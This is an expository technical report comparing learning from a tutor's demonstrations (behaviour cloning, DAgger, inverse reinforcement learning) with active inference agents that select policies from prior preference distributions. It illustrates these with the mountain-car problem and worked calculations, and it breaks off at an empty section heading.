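# Learning from a tutor's demonstrations and choosing policies from prior preferences

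## Two ways to tell an agent what is wanted

A person can tell an artificial agent what is wanted by demonstrating the task or by describing the outcome. In the first approach, called imitation learning or learning from demonstration, a tutor (a human, or a system a human built for the purpose) supplies recorded runs of the wanted behaviour, and the agent learns to behave likewise. In the second, the agent has to find the behaviour itself. Active inference, a framework from neuroscience, has the most explicit version of this second approach. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its world, and it perceives and acts to reduce a bound on surprise, which is how improbable its observations are under that model. The designer writes the wanted outcomes into the model as probable ones, and the agent looks for actions that will bring them about.

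The mountain-car problem, a standard test in reinforcement learning, shows the difference between the two approaches well. A car at the bottom of a valley has to park on the hill to its right, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. *Simulating Active Inference Processes by Message Passing* (van de Laar and de Vries, 2019) starts the car at position −0.5 and sets the target as being at rest at position 0.5. The engine can push with a force of just under 0.04 in either direction. Gravity pulls back hardest at position 0, with a force of 0.05. At the target the pull is only about 0.037, so a car that gets there can stay there. To get past the steep part, the car has to reverse up the opposite slope first and gain speed on the way down, so any method that always reduces the distance to the target fails.

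Suppose a tutor drives the car up the hill and gives the agent a recording. An agent that copies the recording will reverse as the tutor did, but the recording doesn't show that reaching the summit was the purpose. A tutor who wanted the car to visit both slopes, or to cross the valley at speed, might have produced the same run. Now suppose the person gives the agent only a preference for being at rest at position 0.5. This specifies the purpose but not the reversing, which the agent must work out from what it knows about the engine and the hill.

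The difference matters when conditions change. With a stronger engine, the copying agent still backs up the left-hand slope, though it no longer needs to, while an agent with a preference and an up-to-date model drives straight up the hill. But if the second agent wrongly believes its engine is strong, it will drive straight at the hill and stall. The copying agent would have succeeded in that case without understanding the task.

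### States, models and policies

A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For the car, that means position and velocity, because a car at position 0 may reach the top if it is moving fast but not if it is standing still. An *action* is what the agent can choose, here the throttle. An *observation* is the data from its sensors, which can be noisy or incomplete. In *Bayesian Policy Selection Using Active Inference*, Çatal, Nauta and colleagues (2019) hid the velocity from their mountain-car agent, which had to infer it.

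The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, a survey of imitation from states alone, write it as

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, r, \gamma, \rho_0)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the sets of states and actions, $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the expected sum

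$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Imitation learning uses the same process, except that demonstrations replace the reward $r$. A *partially observable* Markov decision process adds a set of observations and a probability $P(o \mid s)$ of each observation $o$ in each state $s$. The agent sees $o$ and has to estimate $s$.

A *generative model* is the agent's own account of how all this works. Çatal and colleagues write it as a joint distribution over sequences of observations, actions and states:

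$$P(\tilde{o}, \tilde{a}, \tilde{s}) = P(\pi)\,P(s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(o_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t)\,P(a_t \mid \pi)$$

From left to right, the factors are the agent's beliefs about which policy $\pi$ it will follow, where it starts, what each state looks like to its sensors, how actions change states, and which action the policy prescribes. The real environment need not match these beliefs. In a second simulation, van de Laar and de Vries placed an agent near a heat source and gave it a model in which temperature fell in proportion to distance, although the true curve had a different shape. The agent still settled at its preferred temperature. Some model errors can therefore be harmless, though a mountain-car agent whose model had the wrong engine strength would do worse.

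*Policy* has two meanings in this literature. In reinforcement learning it is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, written $\Pi(a \mid s, t)$. In active inference it usually means a fixed sequence of actions, $(a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1})$. To avoid confusion, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) call the latter "action sequences" throughout *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. "Push in whichever direction the car is already moving" is a policy in the first sense, and "eight steps of reverse, then twelve forward" is a policy in the second. If a gust of wind pushes the car off course, the rule still gives an action, but the sequence may be useless. Active inference agents commonly deal with this by planning again at every step. The agent of van de Laar and de Vries, for example, carries out the first action of its sequence, observes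 the result and infers a new sequence.

One more quantity comes up constantly. The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $Q$ and $C$ over a finite set of states,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q \,\|\, C] = \sum_s Q(s)\,\log\frac{Q(s)}{C(s)}$$

The divergence is zero when $Q$ and $C$ are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose the car can end up only at the summit or in the valley, and $C$ gives the summit a probability of 0.9. A plan that reaches the summit half the time has a divergence of about 0.51 from $C$ (with natural logarithms), and a plan that reaches it nine times in ten has a divergence of zero. Swapping $Q$ and $C$ in the first case gives 0.37, so the order matters.

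### Three things called preference

In active inference, a *prior preference* is a probability distribution $C$ over states or observations, fixed or learned before the agent acts. The agent tries to bring about the outcomes to which $C$ assigns high probability. $C$ has the same mathematical form as a belief about the future. For example, van de Laar and de Vries's mountain-car agent had a preference that was nearly flat for early time steps and concentrated on position 0.5 and velocity 0 from step 20 onwards. Active inference scores a policy by its expected free energy, which includes the divergence of predicted outcomes from $C$.

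A *reward* or utility function attaches a number to each state, with no requirement that the numbers sum to one or mean anything as probabilities. Da Costa and colleagues give the standard conversion from rewards to a preference distribution:

$$C_\beta(s) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(s))}{\sum_{s'} \exp(\beta R(s'))}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply the distribution favours rewarding states. If the summit has reward 1 and the valley 0, then $\beta = 2.2$ gives the summit a probability of 0.9, as in the example above. Conversely, $\log C$ recovers the rewards only up to scale and an added constant.

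The conversion doesn't make the two interchangeable. A reward maximiser prefers a plan that is certain to reach the summit to one that reaches it nine times in ten. An agent that minimises only the divergence from $C$ prefers the second plan, because $C$ gives the summit a probability of 90 per cent. The second plan matches this exactly and has no divergence, while the certain plan has a divergence of 0.11. A larger $\beta$ shrinks the discrepancy. At $\beta = 5$, $C$ gives the summit a probability of 99.3 per cent. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ grows without limit, an action sequence that minimises the divergence also maximises expected reward.

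A *human comparison* is a different sort of thing again. It is a person's judgement that one output is better than another, and much of the machine learning literature calls it a "preference" without qualification. It is a piece of data about the person. Usually a learning algorithm uses many such judgements to estimate a reward function, and an agent then maximises the estimate. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, use the common Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers run $\xi_1$ to run $\xi_2$ is

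$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_1))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_1)) + \exp(\beta\, r(\xi_2))}$$

where $r(\xi)$ is the total reward along the run. With $\beta = 1$ and a difference in reward of 1, the person picks the better run 73 per cent of the time.

This closely resembles the formula for $C_\beta$, but the two use $\beta$ differently. In $C_\beta$ it describes how strongly the agent seeks rewarding states, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model it describes how reliably a human picks the better option.

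A single comparison also gives fairly little information about the reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of human behaviour as choices from a set of options, and each choice as evidence about a reward the person has in mind. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it, and the reward is a weighted sum of staying off the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching the goal. If a person prefers the path around the rug to the path over it, that rules out every reward function on which walking on the rug is good. Both paths end at the goal, so the choice is no evidence of whether the goal matters. A demonstration in the same room rules out more, because Jeon and colleagues model the tutor as having chosen it over every other possible path, including those that never reach the goal. That extra information depends on an assumption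 about which alternatives the tutor chose from, since nobody listed them. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong too.

### Four kinds of human information

Methods for specifying a task are easier to compare by the input people provide than by the algorithm that processes it. Four kinds of input account for most of these methods.

| Kind | What the person supplies | For the mountain car | What the agent must get elsewhere |
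|---|---|---|---|
| Actions shown | States with the actions taken, $\{(s_t, a_t)\}$ | A log of position, velocity and throttle | What the run was for |
| States shown | States alone, $\{s_t\}$ | A film of the car | What the run was for, and the throttle settings |
| Outcomes described | A target distribution, rule, constraint or instruction | "At rest at 0.5 from step 20" | The route |
| Outcomes scored | A reward function, ratings or comparisons | A reward of 1 at the summit | The route, and the worth of anything unscored |

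Recorded actions are the most direct form of help and the hardest to obtain. A robot can log its own joint angles and motor torques while a person moves its arm, but it can't measure the torques of a person doing the job by hand. Burnwal and colleagues point out that copying actions also requires the tutor and learner to have the same actions available, with the same effects, so a slow robot cannot learn this way from a fast one.

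Recordings of states alone are far more plentiful than recordings that include actions, since any video is one. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) argues for using them because conventional methods cannot learn from footage without actions. A learner can instead infer the missing actions from successive states and then imitate as usual, as *RIDM* (2019) describes.

A description can be a formula or a sentence. A formula, such as a target distribution over position and velocity, needs no interpretation, but whoever writes it must know that those are the right variables. A speaker needs less knowledge to give an instruction such as "do not go over the water", but the machine then has to map the words onto the set of paths they permit. Jeon and colleagues call that mapping the grounding.

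Scores come either from a designer, who writes a reward function once, or from people who judge runs as the agent produces them. Scoring and describing differ little, because a formula converts rewards into a preference distribution and back. For example, Metz and colleagues use "descriptive feedback" to mean a number that a person attaches to a whole class of situations, which this report counts as a score.

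This classification is close to an existing one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which draws on a survey of 141 papers, distinguishes feedback that evaluates, instructs or describes, and adds feedback that people give unintentionally, such as a grimace. Splitting "instructs" by whether the actions are visible gives the four kinds above, but unintentional feedback doesn't fit neatly among them. Jeon and colleagues mention shoes lined up by a front door, which are evidence of what the household wants even though nobody demonstrated anything to the robot.

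Algorithms often convert one kind of input into another, which is a reason to classify methods by their input. Metz and colleagues, for example, trained a reward model on demonstrations by treating each one as preferred in a comparison with random behaviour. They tested six forms of feedback in ten simulated environments. Descriptive feedback generally did best, but demonstrations did best in a swimming task. The feedback was synthetic, computed from trained agents and the true rewards, so the ranking reflects how much information each format can carry. People may be much better at supplying some formats than others.

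When researchers report that an agent solved a task with no examples, they rule out only the two kinds of showing. Van de Laar and de Vries gave their mountain-car agent no demonstration, but they did give it the target, the deadline for reaching it, the starting state and an accurate model of gravity, drag and the engine. The agent worked out for itself that it had to reverse, which is a real result about planning with a goal and physics that people had supplied.

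In the usual reinforcement learning version of the task, the agent starts without a model of the dynamics and, as in *Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference*, receives reward only at the top of the hill. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* describes the mountain car as normally a learning problem, which becomes a problem of inference within a single trial once the agent already knows how its world works. A demonstration that includes actions falls between these two cases, because each recorded step is also a sample of how the car responds to the throttle.

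Whether an agent has been given examples can be debatable. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) presented a mountain-car agent that needed no reward function, but they first let it ride passively through an artificial landscape whose forces they had tuned to carry the car to the summit. This is hard to distinguish from showing the agent the desired states. They acknowledged that the goal was their own, writing that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent."

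## What an agent learns from a tutor's demonstrations

An agent can use recordings of a tutor to copy what the tutor did in each situation, or to work out the tutor's goal and pursue it in its own way. Copying requires only the recordings and a standard supervised learning program. Inferring the goal also requires knowledge of how actions change states (or a chance to practise), and an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their goals. Both methods produce a rule that gives an action for every state, written as $\pi$ in the imitation literature.

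### Copying the actions

Behaviour cloning breaks the demonstrations into pairs, each made up of a state and the action the tutor took there, and fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. With $D$ for the set of pairs, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give the usual objective:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

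The agent learns whichever policy gives the tutor's recorded actions the highest probability. For the mountain car, one recorded pair of state and action might be a car at position −0.6 moving left, and full reverse. The formula doesn't include the goal of reaching the summit, which is an advantage when nobody can put the goal into words. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

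The formula scores the policy only on states the tutor visited, but once the learner is in control, its own actions determine which states come next. A slight steering error puts a car further left than the tutor ever drove. The learner has less data there, so its next error will probably be larger and take the car even further from the tutor's path. Researchers call this compounding error.

The classic bound on the damage comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose the task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the states the tutor visits, the learner picks a different action from the tutor's with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the steps. Now run the learner and the tutor side by side, from the same start and with the same luck. They pass through identical states until they first disagree, and the chance that this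 happens at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, the learner's error rate on the tutor's states at that step. Beyond that point $\varepsilon$ puts no limit on the learner's errors, so assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. There are at most $T$ of those. With $J$ for expected total cost and $\pi^*$ for the tutor's policy,

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \cdot T \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

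If $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$, out of a possible 100. A learner can do this badly if all its errors fall on the first step, because one run in ten then goes wrong immediately and reaches the full 100. If the error rate is the same at every step, the argument gives about 5. By comparison, a classifier with the same error rate on 100 unrelated photographs would make 0.1 mistakes on average, because a mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next.

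### Asking the tutor about the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The tutor performs the task and the learner fits a policy to the recording. Then the learner performs the task, and the tutor supplies the action they would have taken in each state it reaches. The learner adds these states and actions to the earlier data, fits a new policy to all of it and tries again. After several rounds, the data include the states that the learner's mistakes lead to and the actions the tutor would take to recover.

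The bound for this case also has a short proof. Let the learner act for the first few steps and the tutor for the rest, then extend the learner's share by one step. This changes the expected cost only if the learner picks a different action at that step, which has an average probability of $\varepsilon$. Call $u$ the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the tutor takes over straight afterwards. Extending the learner's share $T$ times covers the whole run, so

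$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; u\,T\varepsilon$$

With the same numbers and $u = 1$, the extra cost is at most 0.1, against 10 for cloning.

That hundredfold difference depends on several assumptions. $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the learner's own states, and a rate of 0.001 may be harder to reach on those than on the states in a good demonstration. Setting $u = 1$ assumes the tutor can recover from any single mistake with only one bad step. If a mistake can't be undone, $u$ can be as large as 100 and the bound is 10 again. DAgger's guarantee also has an additive constant, which could easily exceed 0.1 and shrinks only with more rounds of questions. Both figures are worst cases, so their ratio doesn't predict how much better DAgger will do on a given task.

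Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart around a floating track in a video game, and trained a simple linear controller to steer from the game's images. Plain cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, since the laps were nearly all alike and showed nothing about recovering from errors. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In another game, Super Mario Bros., the tutor was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles, a position the planner had never had to escape. DAgger's controller reached such positions during training and learned to get out of them.

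People find DAgger's queries awkward to answer. When control of a robot switches back and forth between the policy and the tutor, the robot oscillates, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that the tutor then struggles to give useful corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the tutor watches, takes over when the robot enters an unsafe state, and hands control back once the robot is safe.

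### How bad is cloning really?

The quadratic bound motivated a family of interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the bound makes cloning look worse than it is. They don't dispute $T^2\varepsilon$ for a given $\varepsilon$, but ask how many demonstrations a learner needs. Older analyses of this question covered a version of cloning that counts mismatched actions. For that version, the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ depends on the number of demonstrated runs and doesn't improve when the runs get longer, even though longer runs contain more data.

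Foster and colleagues instead analyse the logarithmic objective given above, which practitioners already use, and they look at whole runs. Let $\rho$ be the probability that learner and tutor disagree at least once during a run. If the tutor always acts the same way in the same state, $\rho$ is the same whichever of them is in control, because the two runs coincide up to the first disagreement. So moving from the tutor's states to the learner's costs nothing. The loss is at most $R_{\max}\,\rho$, where $R_{\max}$ is the most reward a run can earn. Under the logarithmic objective $\rho$ shrinks as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrated runs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this gives

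$$\text{loss} \;\le\; 8R_{\max}\,\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{n}$$

for a learner that chooses among $K$ candidate policies. The length of the run enters only through $R_{\max}$. If every step can earn up to 1, the loss grows linearly with $T$. If the only reward is a single point for success, length drops out altogether.

In the example above, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 over 100 steps means that $\rho$ is at most 0.1, and the bound is still 10. The two analyses differ on longer tasks. To keep the loss to a tenth of the maximum on a task of 1,000 steps, the agent needs ten times as many demonstrations as at 100 steps under the older analysis, but the same number under the new one. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method, interactive or otherwise, can improve on this linear growth in general, even if every mistake is easy to repair. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari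 game, the loss did not grow with the length of the task.

This weakens the theoretical case for DAgger only under fairly strict conditions. First, the tutor's policy must be among the learner's candidates. When it isn't, errors compound again, according to later work cited in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026). Second, the learner must use the same parameters at every step, as a single neural network does. With a separate policy for each step, cloning's error grows quadratically again, and interaction can help. Third, the tutor must be consistent. If the tutor sometimes acts at random, the worst-case error is again quadratic, and interaction does not fix this in general.

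### When actions are continuous

A learner can match the tutor's action exactly when the actions are buttons or words, but hardly ever when the action is a throttle setting that can take any value in a range. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this undermines both analyses above. Given $n$ points on a curve, a learner can predict the rest of the curve to within about $1/n$ and still never hit a value exactly, so its mismatch rate stays at 100 per cent however much data it gets.

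They then prove that errors can compound far faster than quadratically. On some control problems, the error in use exceeds the error on the tutor's states by a factor that grows as $1.05^T$ until it reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200. This compounding happens even in stable systems, where the effect of a small push fades on its own. The proof uses two possible systems, each with a tutor whose policy keeps that system stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate either tutor poorly.

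The result covers every method that learns from demonstrations alone and produces a smooth policy that depends only on the current state and has the same amount of randomness everywhere. If the system itself may be unstable, every method that learns from demonstrations alone fails on some problem, whatever kind of policy it produces. These problems were built to be hard, however. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also has continuous actions, and its losses didn't grow with the length of the run. Rounding the actions to a finite set introduces an error of its own. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that this error adds to the error from limited data, so more demonstrations cannot remove it.

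Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two common practices in robotics avoid the exponential growth. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions and carries them all out before looking again. This works if the system is stable on its own, because the system has time to settle before the policy reacts to its own errors. In the other practice, the engineer adds small random pushes to the throttle while the tutor drives but records the setting the tutor intended, so the data show how the tutor recovers. Some runs have to stay undisturbed, or the learner picks up a bias. This method also works in unstable systems, provided that the system and the tutor's policy are smooth and the tutor can recover from small pushes. Unlike DAgger, it takes only one round of data collection.

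It is less clear why chunking helps in practice. Lazzati and colleagues studied Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They compared chunking with a policy that chooses a new action at every step, based on an observation from several steps earlier. The delayed policy did as well or better. The human tutors' actions were also easiest to predict from what was visible ten steps earlier, which conflicts with the assumption in most of the theory that a tutor applies a fixed rule to the current observation. The delayed policy's success doesn't contradict the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which shows that chunking is sufficient under certain conditions but doesn't rule out other remedies.

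### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to look for a reward function that would explain them. The agent then maximises that reward. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, motivates the method by asking what you are optimising when you ride a bicycle. Few cyclists could write that objective down, even though most can demonstrate it.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the tutor's policy is optimal for some unknown reward $R$ on states. The value of a state is the discounted reward the tutor collects from there on. Write $P_*$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under the tutor's policy and $P_a$ for the matrix when the agent always takes action $a$. The values are then $(I-\gamma P_*)^{-1}R$. The tutor is optimal if, from every state, the tutor's action leads to states at least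 as valuable on average as any other action would:

$$(P_* - P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_*)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition that rewards must satisfy for the tutor's policy to be optimal, starting from the standard equation for an optimal policy. The condition is a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. Suppose there are only two states, valley and summit, and two actions. "Climb" leads to the summit from either state, and "descend" leads to the valley. If the tutor always climbs, the list reduces to $R(\text{summit}) \ge R(\text{valley})$.

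Many rewards satisfy such a list, including a reward of zero everywhere. The Indian Institute of Science's *Lecture 23* explains that researchers add a secondary objective to choose among these rewards. Maximum-margin methods, for example, select the reward under which the tutor's behaviour outscores the alternatives by the widest margin.

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng found a way to use the idea without settling on the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. The expected reward of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where

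$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

is the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. If the learner's totals equal the tutor's, the learner earns exactly as much as the tutor whatever the weights are. For a car, the features might be "at rest on the summit" and "on the left-hand slope". The algorithm finds weights under which the tutor beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is small. A mixture of the collected policies then roughly matches the tutor's totals. Ge, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lists four-legged walking and simulated highway driving among the applications. A person still has to choose the features, and the agent cannot infer a goal that the features don't express.

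Many different behaviours can produce the same totals. According to *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026), the maximum-entropy method picks the probability distribution over runs that has the highest entropy among those that match. In other words, it assumes nothing about the tutor beyond the feature totals. When actions have predictable effects, the solution is

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp(R(\tau'))}$$

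where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of the run $\tau$. One more unit of reward makes a run 2.7 times as likely. To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the tutor's average feature totals with the model's. It raises the weight of any feature that the tutor collects more of, lowers the weight of any that the tutor collects less of, and stops when the totals agree.

The sum in the denominator covers every possible run, so computing it is infeasible for a real robot. Guided Cost Learning estimates the sum from sampled runs while it trains a policy. A related method, GAIL, trains the learner until its states and actions have the same distribution as the tutor's. Both methods let the learner practise in the environment, where it experiences the consequences of its own errors. This limits compounding error without asking the tutor more questions, but practice can be slow, and dangerous on a physical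 robot.

### A tutor who errs

A clone reproduces the tutor's errors along with everything else. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging out even random errors can require a very large number of recorded runs. In the paper's model, the tutor follows a good policy but with probability $\eta$ at each step takes an action from a noise distribution instead, and the learner has to match the good policy. For a task of $T$ steps, the number of runs the learner needs grows as $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, even if it knows the noise distribution exactly. With errors on 5 per cent of steps and a task of 100 steps, this factor is about 190. Only about 0.6 per cent of such runs are free of errors, so the recordings contain little data about the late stages of a run that has gone well.

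If the learner can instead ask the noisy tutor about states that the learner reaches, the number of rounds grows only as $T^2$. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on sums with a tutor that erred 20 per cent of the time, and on school mathematics problems with an erratic language model as tutor. Asking clearly beat cloning in both tests, and the two were about equal when the tutor was reliable. This is a good argument for DAgger-like methods, and it was absent from the earlier theory because Foster and colleagues measured success against the tutor's recorded behaviour, including its errors. The argument applies only to random errors, since repeated asking can't reveal a mistake that the tutor makes every time.

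The inequalities of Ng and Russell can rule out the tutor's true rewards if the tutor makes mistakes. Suppose the tutor in the two-state example wants to be at the summit and climbs from the valley, but always wanders back down by mistake. Both choices can be optimal only if $R(\text{summit}) = R(\text{valley})$, so this one repeated mistake removes all the evidence that the tutor wanted to be at the summit.

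The maximum-entropy model works better here because it allows for occasional poor runs. If nine in ten otherwise identical runs end at the summit and the other ends in the valley, the fitted reward is higher for the summit by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. An agent that maximises this reward will go to the summit every time and so outperform its tutor. But the fit would be the same if the tutor had gone to the valley on purpose.

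### A tutor with a different body

A car with a weak engine that clones the actions of a car with a strong one drives straight at the hill and stalls, because the same throttle setting has a weaker effect. Problems also arise when the tutor and learner perceive different things. A person guiding a robot often sees things that its cameras don't, so the person may choose different actions for the same camera image, and the robot can't detect why. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) derives a bound for tutors who act on such hidden information. This bound also grows with $T^2$, and it reduces to $T^2\varepsilon$ when nothing is hidden.

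An inferred reward can still work when the learner's body differs from the tutor's, because the weak car can use it to plan its own route to the summit. Methods that match the tutor's behaviour lack this advantage, even though they belong to the same family. The strong-engined tutor never visits the left-hand slope, so GAIL would steer the weak car away from the only route that works. Matching feature totals fails in the same way if one of the features is time spent on that slope.

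The inference also depends on a correct model of the tutor's body. If a tutor with a weak engine backs up the left-hand slope and the algorithm assumes the engine is strong, the algorithm will infer that the tutor enjoys that slope, because a car with a strong engine doesn't need to reverse.

### A task no human can perform

If nobody can do the task, a cloning algorithm has no successful run to copy. Its guarantees don't help either, because they only compare the learner's performance with the tutor's. Sometimes people can build a tutor instead. The planner that Ross and colleagues used for Super Mario Bros. had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact consequences of each move, which no human player can do. The learner received only features of the visible scene. People supplied the simulator and the planner's objective.

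Inverse reinforcement learning can sometimes infer a goal from failed attempts, but the result depends heavily on the reward features. Suppose a hill is climbable, but no human driver has ever reached the summit. If the only feature is "at the summit", the tutor's total for that feature is zero. The maximum-entropy algorithm compares this total with that of a model in which some runs reach the summit, so it keeps lowering the feature's weight and infers that the tutor wants to avoid the summit. If the feature is height, the same failed runs get higher than random driving would, so the weight is positive and an agent that maximises the inferred reward will head for the summit.

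## How prior preferences select a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour, whereas an active inference agent starts with a goal, written as a preference distribution $C$, and uses it to choose a policy, which here means a fixed sequence of actions. The agent scores each candidate policy by its expected free energy, $G$, and favours policies with low scores.

### From a preference to an action

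The agent first runs its generative model forward under each candidate policy. This gives $Q(s_t \mid \pi)$, the probability of each state at each future step if the agent follows policy $\pi$. It then scores these predictions. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, use a score for one future step that amounts to

$$G_t(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(s_t \mid \pi) \,\|\, C(s_t)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s_t \mid \pi)}\, H[P(o_t \mid s_t)]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \text{novelty}$$

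Risk is the divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how noisy the agent expects its observations to be. Entropy, $H$, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when the outcome is certain and $\ln n$ when $n$ outcomes are equally likely. Novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about its own model. The policy's total, $G(\pi)$, is the sum over its steps.

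Next, the agent converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{\exp(-\gamma\, G(\pi))}{\sum_{\pi'} \exp(-\gamma\, G(\pi'))}$$

Çatal and colleagues explain that the precision $\gamma$ controls how random the choice of policy is. At $\gamma = 0$ every policy is equally likely, and at high values the agent nearly always chooses the policy with the lowest score. Torresan and colleagues also penalise policies that fit badly with what the agent has observed so far. Their agents keep no record of their own actions, so they have to infer which policy they have been following.

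Finally, the agent can either take the next action of the most probable policy or add up the probabilities of all the policies that prescribe each action and take the action with the highest total. The second method is called Bayesian model averaging. Suppose one policy has a probability of 0.4 and starts with a left turn, while two others have 0.3 each and start with a right turn. An agent that uses averaging turns right, because the right turn has a total probability of 0.6.

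This choice had a large effect in the experiment of Torresan and colleagues, where agents had to cross a three-by-three grid. There were 256 candidate policies, a number that grows exponentially with policy length, and only six policies reached the far corner. Some agents gave some failing policies a higher probability than working ones, but usually still reached the corner because the working policies all began with one of two correct moves and had a higher combined probability than the failing ones.

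### Goal, floor and hole

A small example shows the calculation. An agent can end up at a goal, on bare floor or in a hole, and its preferences for these are (0.80, 0.19, 0.01). It has three policies. A short route reaches the goal with probability 0.8 but otherwise ends in the hole. A long route never goes near the hole but reaches the goal only six times in ten, and otherwise leaves the agent on the floor. The agent can also stay put on the floor. It can see where it is and has nothing to learn about its model, so ambiguity and novelty are both zero and $G$ is just the risk. For the two routes,

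$$G(\text{short}) = 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.80} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.01} \approx 0.60$$

$$G(\text{long}) = 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.80} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.19} \approx 0.13$$

The table gives the results for $\gamma = 1$, along with those for a second set of preferences.

| Policy | Predicted goal, floor, hole | $G$ with $C$ = (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) | Probability | $G$ with $C$ = (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | Probability |
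|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Long route | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Stay put | 0, 1, 0 | 1.66 | 0.12 | 2.30 | 0.06 |

The first preferences select the long route, even though it reaches the goal less often. The short route's whole score comes from the hole, which it leads to with 20 times the probability that $C$ assigns. The second preferences also give the goal 0.80 but split the remainder equally between floor and hole, and they select the short route. A designer who thought mainly about the goal might have specified either set of preferences.

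Raising $\gamma$ to 10 would give the long route a probability of 0.99 under the first preferences, but changing $\gamma$ does not change the order of the policies. A preference of exactly zero for the hole would make the short route's score infinite and its probability zero, however good the route was otherwise. A zero in $C$ therefore rules an outcome out absolutely, and a designer who wants the agent to weigh a danger against a benefit has to give the danger a small positive preference.

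A person supplied the agent's preferences, the list of policies, the predicted consequences of each policy and the value of $\gamma$, but nobody showed the agent a route. The agent itself only compared the policies.

### Ambiguity and novelty

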